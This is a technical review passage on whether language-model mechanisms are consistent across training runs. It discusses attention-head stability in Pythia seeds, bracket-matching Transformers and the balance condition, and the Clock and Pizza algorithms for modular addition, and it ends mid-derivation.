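CKA suits the residual stream because rotating one run's vectors doesn't change the CKA score. But the score for heads can fall when two runs divide the same work differently among their heads. This difference may partly explain a higher score for the stream.

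The two measures also have different baselines. For unrelated random vectors with p entries and n inputs, the dot-product version of CKA has an expected value of about p/(n + p). With the 512-entry vectors of the smaller models, this is 0.84 for 100 inputs, such as one vector per prompt, and 0.11 for 4,000 inputs, such as one per token. Real vectors are less varied than random ones, so these aren't the actual baselines in the experiment, but they show that CKA can be high even when vectors are unrelated. Bali and colleagues note that CKA can mislead, and that it can also underestimate similarity when two runs differ by a transformation it doesn't allow for.

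Researchers could compare attention heads and the residual stream on one scale by applying CKA to both. For the heads, they could arrange a layer's attention weights in a single table, as Wu, Belinkov and colleagues do. They could then shuffle the prompts to find a baseline score for each. Even so, the residual stream has an advantage, because it still contains the vectors of the input tokens, which are the same in every run.

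In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new runs of the five smallest Pythia models, which have 14 to 410 million weights. With the original runs, this makes ten seeds at each size. They trained probes to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentence structure, from the models' hidden vectors, and the probes' accuracy differed little between seeds. But each run had its own probe, which could adapt to however that run stored the information. The result therefore shows that different runs contain similar amounts of this information, but not whether they use it in the same way.

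### Are unstable heads more important?

Differences between runs matter more if the unstable heads contribute to the model's performance. Bali and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much the model's perplexity rose. They then correlated this rise with the heads' stability within each layer. The correlations tended to become more negative in deeper layers, meaning that removing an unstable head there generally raised perplexity more than removing a stable one.

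The individual correlations were small and noisy, as Bali and colleagues acknowledge. A correlation across eight heads has to exceed about 0.71 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and one across twelve heads has to exceed 0.58. The trend over layers is stronger evidence than any single correlation, but it comes from one anchor run per configuration. The abstract of *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* nevertheless states without qualification that unstable heads in deeper layers become more important than their peers. The paper's lay summary for the ICML 2026 conference limits the claim to "some deeper layers".

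Redundancy could also produce the correlation. If a layer has three nearly identical heads, each is easy to match with a head in another run, and removing one does little damage because the other two still work. A head with no near copies is harder to match and harder to replace. Repeating the analysis with heads that are equally distinctive within their own run would show whether instability and importance are related apart from redundancy.

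The experiment makes it unlikely that the unstable heads are all useless. So a researcher can't ignore the poorly matched heads in the deeper layers and conclude from the well-matched ones that two runs work the same way.

### Runs with similar scores can give different answers

Some of the variation in heads may accompany variation in behaviour. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of runs of the same model size using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If four answers are equally popular, this means that two runs agree on about 63% of questions, compared with 25% by chance. Two runs can therefore have nearly the same accuracy and still disagree on more than a third of the questions.

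Correlations between runs can hide such differences. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) discuss models that ignore context and predict every word from its overall frequency. If one model exaggerates the differences in frequency and another flattens them, the log probabilities they assign to words will still be almost perfectly correlated, even though the probabilities are quite different. Fehlauer and colleagues therefore measure the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, much as JSD compares two rows of attention.

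Van der Wal and colleagues found that two of the ten 410-million-weight runs had sudden spikes in prediction error during training and unusually low final accuracy. A seed baseline that used two of the ten runs, picked at random, would have a 38% chance of including at least one of these faulty runs. That could make the baseline much larger than usual and hide a real difference between architectures. The outliers are easy to see when all ten runs are compared.

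In these runs, the seed determines both the starting weights and which documents appear together in each training batch. If a head appears in different layers in two runs, either source of randomness could be responsible.

### Previous-token heads in 36 Pythia runs

Trott tracked previous-token heads, rather than whole layers, in nine of the runs at each of four Pythia sizes. For each head, Trott averaged the share of each token's attention that went to the token just before it, using English stories of about 1,000 words. The highest average in a model shows how strongly its best previous-token head has developed. Trott computed it at 16 points during training.

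This maximum rose sharply at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in every run. A single smooth curve fitted to the data from all seeds and sizes explained 95% of the variation. The average correlation between two runs' curves was 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when they were different sizes. In larger models, the rise began slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

The runs do agree in timing, but the R² overstates how closely. Twelve of the 16 measurements come from the first 1,000 steps, and for most of that period every model is near its low starting point. Any curve that stays flat and then rises will fit those points well. The measurements support an onset between about step 500 and step 2,000, which is a narrow window in a run of 143,000 steps, but they don't show that the runs follow the same course within that window.

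The location of these heads varied more, as the split between layers 3 and 4 in the smallest model shows. This doesn't affect the maximum, which is taken from the best head anywhere in the model. Trott also notes that the study classified heads by where they attend and didn't test what they contribute to predictions.

### Five ways for mechanisms to correspond

To describe such mixed results, Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" between mechanisms in different models. The examples in the table involve the induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It does this using information from a previous-token head.

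| Axis | Two mechanisms correspond if they | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Functional** | do the same job | Both runs have a head that continues repeated sequences |
| **Positional** | are in the same layer or at the same relative depth | Both heads are about halfway through the model |
| **Developmental** | form at the same point in training | Both heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| **Relational** | work with other components in the same way | Both heads depend on an earlier previous-token head |
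| **Configurational** | occupy similar regions of weight space or activation space | The heads' weights form similar geometric structures |

Trott argues that two circuits need to agree only on the functional axis to count as the same, though agreement on the other axes strengthens the case. Induction heads agree well on the first four axes, according to earlier work cited by Trott. Trott's own study of previous-token heads tested two axes and found strong agreement on the developmental axis but limited agreement on the positional one.

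Under the stability score of Bali and colleagues, a head scores well only if the other run has a similar attention map in the same layer. A low score could therefore mean that the pattern is missing or that it is in a different layer. Their other version removes the positional requirement by allowing matches from any layer. Neither version directly tests whether heads have the same function, since heads with similar maps can carry different information.

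### Heads that help with ambiguous words

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) tested what particular heads do. They gave Pythia models short sentences containing an ambiguous word, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". A model that distinguishes the two meanings should give "lamb" different vectors in the two sentences. They measured how well the distance between the vectors predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for the 14-million-weight model and 52% for the 410-million-weight model.

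In the smaller model, two heads in layer 3 began attending from the ambiguous word to the word before it at about the time performance improved. On average, one of them put 0.76 of its attention on "marinated" and similar clues. When Rivière and Trott changed the sentences to forms like "friendly sort of lamb", this head attended mainly to "of", so it was behaving largely as a previous-token head. The other head still attended to "friendly".

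Rivière and Trott then disabled the heads' query and key matrices, which stops a head from choosing tokens by content but leaves its value-output path intact. Disabling these heads, separately or together, lowered the model's score by about 21 percentage points more, as a share of its original score, than disabling other heads in the same layer. The attention patterns therefore helped the model distinguish between meanings, at least in this run.

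Nine other seeds of the 14-million-weight model gave a result much like Trott's. The largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every run. The head that attended most to the clue was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

This is probably not independent confirmation, because both studies used the same nine runs and may have located many of the same heads. In the original sentences, the clue always comes directly before the ambiguous word, so a previous-token head will score highly on either measure. Rivière and Trott also ran their altered-sentence and head-disabling experiments only on the main release. The results from the other nine runs therefore show that the attention pattern recurs, but not whether the heads contribute equally to the task in each run.

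### Why a head type can recur in dissimilar layers

Every run can have a previous-token head even when whole layers have low similarity between runs, partly because a layer's stability is an average over all its heads. Suppose a layer has eight heads. One is a previous-token head whose best match in the other run scores 0.95, and the other seven score 0.60. The layer's stability is 0.64, only 0.04 higher than if all eight heads scored 0.60.

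A head's stability score drops further when the head forms in different layers in different runs. Suppose a previous-token head forms in layer 3 in five of nine runs and in layer 4 in the other four. If the anchor is one of the five, four of the other eight runs have a matching head in layer 3, which scores 0.95. In the remaining four, the closest head in layer 3 is unrelated and scores perhaps 0.30. The head's stability then averages about 0.63, even though every run contains an almost perfect copy of it.

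A head's type also depends on only part of its attention map. Two heads that each give 0.6 of their attention to the previous token both count as previous-token heads. If the other 0.4 goes to a different token in each head, their attention patterns have a cosine similarity of only 0.69, as with the shared sink.

By contrast, a recurring head can make two layers look similar under Kazemnejad and colleagues' minimum distance. In the layer with matches of 0.95 and 0.60, the smallest cosine distance is 0.05 and the average is 0.36, so a shared previous-token head could bring a NoPE layer close to a T5 layer on its own. Finding the same head type in two models is good evidence that they share one step of their processing, but it doesn't test the other heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes a two-layer model with 16 heads, including two previous-token heads, one current-token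 head and two induction heads. If all five recurred in a second run, the roles of the other eleven would still need a separate comparison.

### Counting the heads that carry an answer

Researchers can also compare runs by intervening on the heads, without matching their attention maps. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained identically except for the random seed. The models had to complete a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then describes John giving something to someone, where the correct next word is "Mary". All five were at least 98.9% accurate.

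To find the heads that carried the answer, He and colleagues ran each model on a second sentence in which the other name was repeated, so that the correct answer was "John". They copied the outputs of selected heads at the last token from this run into the original one. The swap succeeded if the model then preferred "John". In each of the five models, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads succeeded more than 90% of the time, and no single head did. At a 95% threshold, some models still needed two heads and others needed three.

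At the lower threshold, the same number of heads was enough to carry the answer in every seed. The difference between seeds at the 95% threshold may be small, since a pair of heads that succeeds 94.9% of the time falls short and one that succeeds 95.1% of the time passes. He and colleagues also saw the number of heads needed at the 95% threshold change within a single run, going from two to three and back to two during the second half of training while the model's accuracy stayed above 97%.

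## Can equally accurate models attend in very different ways?

Wen and colleagues showed that equally accurate models can attend in very different ways, using a proof and an experiment on small Transformers that learn to match brackets. In a language model, it is often unclear which tokens a head needs to attend to, so it's hard to tell whether a difference between two runs matters. In bracket matching, by contrast, a simple rule determines the right answer, and earlier researchers had a definite idea of what the attention should look like.

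### Brackets and the top of the stack

A Dyck language consists of all properly nested sequences of one or more kinds of bracket. With round and square brackets, "([])()" belongs to the language but "([)]" doesn't. A model reads part of a sequence and predicts which brackets may come next. Any opening bracket may come next unless the depth, meaning the number of brackets currently open, has reached its maximum. Closing brackets are harder to predict because they must match the most recent bracket that is still open. For example, after "([]", the only closing bracket allowed is ")".

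A programmer would keep a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its matching closing bracket appears. The bracket on top then determines which closing bracket can come next. A Transformer has no stack, but a head could get the same information by attending from the latest token to the bracket that would be on top.

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, found attention of this kind in models with two layers of four heads. When each sequence began with a start marker, at least one second-layer head gave its largest weight to the top of the stack for every closing bracket they checked, at all the lengths used in training. Without the marker, this almost never happened with two kinds of bracket, although the model was still close to perfect at those lengths. On longer sequences, of 76 to 100 brackets, the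 model with the marker was 93% accurate and the one without it 15%.

*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) gives a hand-built version of the stack-like solution. In the first layer, a head attends evenly to all the tokens so far, with a value of 1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. After "([]", the average is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3, and multiplying by the position, 3, gives a depth of 1. The second layer attends to the opening bracket at the matching depth. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) proves that a model can also do the task without positional encoding, because the causal mask and a start marker let it compute position and depth.

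### Matched pairs must cancel

Wen and colleagues asked what every successful solution has in common. They studied two-layer Transformers with a "minimal" first layer, meaning that the vector it passes on for each token depends only on the token's bracket type and depth. For such a model to predict optimally at every length, the second layer has to satisfy a balance condition. If s is the attention score a query gives to a bracket and v is that bracket's value vector, then for every matched pair

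exp(s_open) × v_open + exp(s_close) × v_close = 0

The exponentials are the attention weights before softmax divides them by their total. A matched pair of brackets must therefore add nothing to the head's output, except possibly the same number in every entry, which the normalization step that follows removes. The condition applies when the query is a closing bracket that leaves another bracket open, since only then does the model have to look back to work out the next closing bracket.

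The proof adapts the pumping lemma, a tool from formal language theory that repeats part of a string until a machine fails. The sequences "(()" and "[()" end in the same token at the same depth, but the first needs ")" next and the second needs "]". Inserting more copies of "()" after the outer bracket doesn't change which bracket each sequence needs. Suppose the outer bracket contributes (1, 0) if it is round and (0, 1) if it is square, and each matched pair leaves a remainder of (0.1, 0.1). With one pair, the totals are (1.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.1), which point in clearly different directions. With 100 pairs, they are (11, 10) and (10, 11), and their cosine similarity is 0.995.

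Normalization rescales both totals to the same length, so the model can use only their directions to determine which bracket to close. As the number of intervening pairs grows, the directions converge and the model can no longer give different answers. If each pair adds nothing to the totals, the directions stay the same regardless of the number of pairs.

Stack-like attention satisfies the condition approximately by making both terms tiny, but softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. If every closed bracket gets a thousandth of the weight given to the top of the stack, 500 closed pairs together get as much weight as the top. For sequences of limited length, Wen and colleagues prove a weaker version of the theorem, in which near-optimal predictions require only approximate balance.

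### Why even attention is enough

A model can also satisfy the balance condition while attending equally to every token. The attention weights within each pair are then equal, so the closing bracket's value only has to be the negative of its partner's. One way to do this is to give every combination of bracket type and depth its own entry in the value vector. For the sequence "([()", the entries are:

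| Token | Round, depth 1 | Square, depth 2 | Round, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **[** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **(** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **)** | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Sum** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sum shows which brackets are still open. The current depth is 2, so the feed-forward block uses the entries for depth 2, which encode a square bracket, to predict "]". Uniform attention produces the average instead of the sum, but normalization removes this difference in scale.

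Wen and colleagues conclude that a two-layer Transformer with uniform attention can generate a Dyck language at any length, given a causal mask and a start marker. Its attention maps would not show which brackets match, because the model would do all the matching through its value vectors.

Many uneven attention maps also work. If a head gives an opening bracket three times as much weight as its partner, the partner's value vector can be three times as long to compensate. The condition fixes the ratio of weights within each pair, but the head can still give some pairs more weight than others.

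### Forty training runs

These results show that varied solutions exist, but training might always find the same one. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences with two kinds of bracket, nested up to four deep. They trained each design from 40 random initializations, and the models reached at least 97% accuracy. They then compared the second-layer attention maps of different runs by squared Frobenius distance, summed over the rows. Forty runs form 780 pairs, and the averages were:

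| Model | Average distance | Share of random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| **With positional encoding** | 2.20 | 0.77 |
| **NoPE** | 2.27 | 0.80 |
| **Minimal first layer** | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| **Random maps** | 2.85 | 1.00 |

On average, the attention maps of two accurate runs of the ordinary models were therefore more than three-quarters as far apart as two random maps. Each layer has only one head, so the order of the heads can't explain this. Positional encoding made little difference to how much the runs varied, but these averages don't measure the distance between models with positional encoding and NoPE models.

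When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer in its minimal form, most of the variation disappeared. Under their balance theorem, models in this setting can have very different attention maps, but training mostly produced similar ones. The variation was large in models that learned their own first layer, which the theorem doesn't cover. So the proof and the experiment support the same conclusion, but for different kinds of model. The 0.24 may also partly reflect broader attention, which tends to lower squared distances.

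### How much can one row contribute?

A ratio of 0.77 doesn't mean that 77% of the attention is unrelated. Random maps are far from the maximum distance. Also, a single row can contribute up to 2 to the total, so two sharp maps could differ in only one row and still have a total close to the observed average.

The average distance between pairs can also hide groups of similar runs. If the 40 runs had split into two groups of 20, with identical maps inside each group and a distance of 4.3 between the groups, the average would again be 2.2. The distribution of the 780 distances would distinguish two shared solutions from 40 different ones.

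Some of the variation probably comes from rows that don't affect the answer. When the latest token is an opening bracket, its own type determines which bracket can close next, so the model doesn't need to attend to earlier tokens. Half the tokens in a balanced sequence are opening brackets, and training does little to make their rows match across runs. Comparing only the rows of closing brackets would show how much the runs differ where attention matters. The variation is unlikely to be limited to opening brackets, though, because Wen and colleagues also report that typical maps don't exactly match the stack-like pattern.

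The distance depends heavily on the sequences. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment on Dyck prefixes, which can end with brackets still open, and found an average variation between 11.92 and 14.51. Longer texts don't explain why this exceeds chance, since two random maps of a 100-token text are only about 6.4 apart when every row the causal mask allows is equally likely. The trained models were further apart than random maps because their attention was sharper and pointed to different places.

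Another appendix experiment used deeper models. Their first-layer attention was close to uniform, but attention in the second and third layers varied by far more than the random baseline of 3.33. The hand-built solution uses a nearly uniform first layer to count depth, so the runs may count depth in the same way but use the result differently.

### Longer sequences expose the differences

Two models that both reach 97% accuracy at training lengths may still behave differently on longer inputs. The balance condition suggests why. If each matched pair leaves behind 1% of an open bracket's contribution, the remainder after ten pairs is 10%, which is probably too small to cause errors, but after 100 pairs it is as large as the contribution of an open bracket.

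Wen and colleagues measured each model's balance violation, the extent to which its matched pairs fail to cancel. Among models with the minimal first layer, those with larger violations tended to be less accurate on sequences longer than those in training. They then added contrastive regularization, which penalizes a model during training for changing its prediction when a balanced sequence comes before the input. Such a sequence never changes the correct answer. The penalty reduced the balance violation and improved accuracy on longer sequences.

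The improvement under the penalty is better evidence than the correlation alone because the penalty changed the training directly. But the penalty rewards any way of ignoring irrelevant brackets, so the improvement may not come entirely from better balance. And on Dyck prefixes, the correlation between balance and length generalization disappeared.

Models can also learn different rules from the same training data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 Transformers to decide whether a sequence of round brackets was valid. In the training data, every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a model could do equally well on that data by counting brackets or by checking the nesting.

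All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on sequences like those in training. Li and colleagues then tested them on sequences such as "))((())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but the wrong nesting. Some models rejected nearly all of these sequences, and others accepted nearly all. A third, smaller group classified them by their first symbol alone, although they didn't use that shortcut on familiar data. Depth, weight decay and the random seed all influenced which rule a model learned, and no one-layer model learned nesting. *Patterning* (2026) uses the same task as a test case because several algorithms fit the same training data.

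Attention on familiar sequences helped predict a model's rule. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention from the end marker distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Two- and three-layer models with such a head were more likely to reject badly nested sequences. So some of the variation in attention between these equally accurate models was associated with a difference in behaviour.

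Li and colleagues also replaced the attention in every head with uniform attention. Accuracy on familiar sequences fell by only 0.6% on average, close to what Wen and colleagues' theorem would suggest. However, familiar sequences require only counting, which uniform attention does easily, so this is a weaker test than matching several kinds of bracket. On the badly nested sequences, the replacement made models with one type of nesting-related head much less likely to follow the nesting rule and models with another type much more likely to. The second type of head therefore worked against the rule, even though its presence predicted that a model would follow it.

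### Some models do learn the stack pattern

Two later studies found much more uniform results in models of about the same size. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer models with one head per layer on 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. Across three random seeds, the solutions resembled the hand-built one, in which the first layer attends broadly to find the depth and the second attends to the most recent open bracket.

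Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used the same language and some harder ones, with up to 40 kinds of bracket and 18 levels of nesting. At closing brackets, the models' second layer put at least 98% of its attention on the top of the stack, compared with 1% to 2% under uniform attention. When they blocked attention to that token in the harder languages, accuracy on pairs at least ten tokens apart fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random token instead lowered it by about one point. These models relied on stack-like attention, even though the theorem shows that a model could do without it.

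The larger languages may explain the difference. A head that attends evenly has to pass on the whole stack, while a stack-like head passes on only the top. Two types of bracket and four levels give eight combinations of type and depth to keep apart, while 20 types and ten levels give 200. The vectors in these two studies had at most 64 entries. A model could store the stack more compactly than one entry per combination, but this would still be harder to learn. Sharma and colleagues varied the number of bracket types only between 20 and 40, so their results don't show at what size stack-like attention would replace even attention.

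The studies also measured different things. Sharma and colleagues looked at closing brackets and recorded how much attention reached one particular token, while Wen and colleagues summed the differences over every row. Two models could both score 98% on the first measure and still differ greatly on the second.

Even in the harder languages, Sharma and colleagues report one additional run with comparable accuracy in which the first layer's attention specialized instead of the second's. The layers involved also varied between runs when they trained models to match a verb to its subject in simple English sentences. In three of four runs, blocking the second layer's attention to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, some of the information went through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when they blocked both layers.

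Models that agree closely on familiar sequences can diverge on new ones. Friedman and colleagues simplified a trained model by reducing its second-layer queries and keys to as few as four dimensions. The simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on bracket structures from the training data, but its predictions and attention maps differed considerably on new structures. The researchers also tried giving all the attention to the highest-scoring token. This preserved the model's predictions on new structures but made it slightly more accurate than the original on sequences nested more deeply than those in training. Anyone comparing two models' attention maps should therefore test the models on longer and more deeply nested sequences, as well as on sequences they already handle perfectly.

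### From single components to circuits

Wen and colleagues extend their criticism from attention maps to individual weight matrices. They prove that a large enough Transformer with random weights very probably contains a close approximation of any given smaller Transformer. Setting selected weights to zero uncovers this approximation, and the remaining weights keep their random values. Inspecting one matrix may therefore reveal little about what the whole model computes.

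They criticise what they call "myopic" interpretability, or methods "based on examining individual components only". They leave open whether circuit-level work can recover the algorithm these models use. They also do not rule out readable attention patterns, since the architecture or the training process may favour stack-like solutions in practice.

The experiments use very small models with a single head per layer, and test them on only a few sequences. Larger models can divide the work among more heads, which could increase the variety of solutions, but natural text also requires many other skills, which might limit that variety. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports a circuit that recognizes nested brackets in a Transformer trained on natural language, and describes it as the first found outside models trained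 specifically on brackets. The paper doesn't examine how the heads in that circuit relate to the hand-written algorithms and, citing Wen and colleagues, says it is unclear whether Transformers learn anything similar in practice.

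## Do different attention patterns mean different algorithms?

Different attention patterns don't always mean different algorithms. Researchers disagree about what they mean even in the best-understood example, modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a small Transformer that learned where to attend with one that had to attend evenly, and concluded that the two used different algorithms. Later researchers examined the same two trained models and concluded that both used the same algorithm.

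### Numbers on a circle

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. A network can compute this by adding angles. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer Transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. In the models they studied most closely, the embedding (the vector a model learns for each token) arranged the 59 numbers on several circles at once. On each circle, the number a has the coordinates

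(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/59

The whole number k, the circle's frequency, is the number of places around the circle from a to a + 1. On a circle with frequency 17, 0 and 1 are 17 places apart, while 0 and 7 are neighbours, because 7 × 17 is one more than a multiple of 59.

The learned-attention model was a standard one-layer Transformer without a causal mask. The constant-attention model had the same parts but gave both tokens the same fixed weight. Both models answered every test problem correctly.

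### The Clock

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. Nanda and colleagues had described it earlier in 2023, in a similar model. It has three steps:

1. Place a and b on a circle.
2. Compute the coordinates of a + b by multiplying the coordinates of a and b:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

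On the 12-hour clock, 10 has coordinates (0.5, −0.87) and 3 has (0, 1). The second step gives (0.87, 0.5), the position of 1 o'clock.

Attention can supply the multiplication in this step because a head multiplies a token's value by an attention weight that can depend on the other token. If the weights are constant, the attention layer can only add the two vectors, so the constant-attention model must compute the answer another way.

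### The Pizza

The Pizza algorithm starts with the same circles but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°, half the angle of the correct answer. Every pair that adds to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, at either 15° or 195°. The lines for different answers divide the disc into slices, which gives the algorithm its name.

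To find the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle and treat the two ends of each line alike. Zhong and colleagues show that absolute values are enough to do this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For a midpoint (x, y), the network can compute

u = |x| − |y|

v = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

and give each candidate c the score u cos(wc) + v sin(wc). In the example, u is 0.18 and v is 0.09. The score is 0.21 for 1 o'clock, 0.18 for 12 and 0.17 for 2, so the correct answer wins narrowly. The feed-forward block can compute absolute values easily with ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

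In general, the Pizza score is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This score is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the two inputs. The factor is 0.97 for 12 and 1, which are close together, but 0.26 for 10 and 3. It is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre of the circle, so the algorithm can't distinguish the two sums.

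A model can compensate by using several circles, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention model, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the learned-attention model. On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention model's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

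### Two signatures in the scores

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify models automatically:

| | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradient symmetricity** | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| **Distance irrelevance** | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to either input has the same effect on a candidate's score. For inputs a and b and candidate c, it is the cosine similarity between the gradients of c's score with respect to the embeddings of a and b. Zhong and colleagues averaged it over 100 random combinations of a, b and c.

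A pure Pizza scores 100%, since only the midpoint matters. For a pure Clock, the similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs. At 33%, the learned-attention model is closer to a Clock but far from a perfect one. The constant-attention model's high score is less informative because it follows largely from the design. The rest of the network receives only the sum of the two vectors, apart from a direct connection that carries the second token's vector past the attention layer. Any algorithm that used that sum would score highly.

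Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs that are the same distance apart, as a share of its variation over all pairs. Suppose two pairs at one distance both score 10 and two pairs at another distance both score 2. The measure is 0 because distance explains all the variation. If each distance instead has one pair that scores 10 and one that scores 2, the measure is 1. Zhong and colleagues report typical values of 0 to 0.4 for the Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for the Clock.

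Distance irrelevance is undefined for a pure Clock, because a pure Clock gives every correct answer the same score and the formula then divides zero by zero. The learned-attention model's distance irrelevance of 0.85 therefore describes its departures from a pure Clock, which happen not to depend much on distance. Zhong and colleagues unexpectedly found that these departures depended on the sum of the inputs instead.

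### Turning attention up

To see when models switch between the two algorithms, Zhong and colleagues mixed learned and constant attention in different proportions. For an attention rate r between 0 and 1, the weights were

r × learned weights + (1 − r) × 1

At a rate of 0.5, the row (0.8, 0.2) becomes (0.9, 0.6). In models of width 128 (the length of each token's vector), low rates produced Pizza-like models and high rates produced Clock-like ones, with a clear transition between them. Some models near the transition may have used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

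Wider models needed a higher attention rate before they switched to the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, whose weights are single numbers at any width. Following this trend to width 1,024, they found, after several tries, a model with fully learned attention that had a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which makes it a Pizza by their definition. So learned attention makes the Clock signature more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

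These comparisons cover only some of the runs. Of the accurate one-layer models, 34% had embeddings that were circular enough to include, and only 6% to 12% of the models with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues thought the rest, whose embeddings looked like lines or looping curves, might use other algorithms.

The later paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation, tracing these shapes to how the embeddings were plotted. Two components with the same frequency formed a circle when plotted together, but components with different frequencies formed a curve that looked like a new kind of solution.

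### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem breaks a large modular problem into smaller ones. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A network could compute each remainder separately and then find the number that fits both.

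Because 59 is prime, the exact theorem doesn't help, but each circle can provide a similar clue. With frequency 17, the numbers 3, 10 and 17 are neighbours on the circle, so the activity of neurons with that frequency can show that the answer is close to 10 on the circle, but barely differs between 10 and 3 or 17. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Other frequencies give the numbers different neighbours, and adding up the clues singles out the answer.

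The table shows how this works when the correct answer is 10. It uses three frequencies that Zhong and colleagues found in their constant-attention model, and each entry is cos(2πk(c − 10)/59), the support that frequency k gives to candidate c:

| Candidate | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| **3** | 0.99 | −0.62 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
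| **31** | 0.95 | 0.91 | −0.53 | 1.33 |

Frequency 3 separates 10 from 3, but separating 10 from 31 needs frequency 44. Using a simplified model with randomly chosen frequencies, McCracken and colleagues estimate that the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 59, about four would give an even chance of one answer scoring clearly above the others. In trained networks, the number also grew logarithmically as the modulus rose into the thousands, whether attention was constant, learned or absent.

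McCracken and colleagues also found that most first-layer neurons in all three kinds of network could be closely approximated by the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b. In a large share of the training settings they tried, replacing the neurons with fitted waves left accuracy at 100%.

McCracken and colleagues describe the Clock and the Pizza as different circuits that carry out the same strategy, so their abstract algorithm is compatible with the distinction between the two. They compare the algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of points, which programmers can implement with different data structures.

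The abstract algorithm is also very broad. One of the paper's theorems is that neurons are active only on approximate cosets or combinations of them, but according to the paper's appendix, this is true of any wave-shaped neuron. The evidence for the algorithm therefore comes mainly from how well the waves fit. This evidence rules out some solutions, such as memorizing a table of sums or adding digit by digit and carrying, but it can't distinguish between networks that combine waves in different ways.

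### The same disc in both models

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the two kinds of attention lead to the same internal representation, and that there are therefore no separate Clock and Pizza circuits. They studied groups of neurons instead of single ones. For each first-layer neuron, they recorded the value entering its ReLU for all 3,481 pairs of inputs and used a Fourier transform to find the neuron's main frequency. They then clustered neurons that shared a main frequency.

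They examined each cluster with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In the two models that Zhong and colleagues released as examples of the Clock and the Pizza, two directions explained more than 99% of the variation. In both models, the pairs of inputs formed a disc, as the midpoints do in the Pizza.

A theorem in the paper explains when this happens. It assumes that each neuron in a cluster computes

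cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where the phases φ and ψ determine where the two waves peak. If φ and ψ are equal, this becomes

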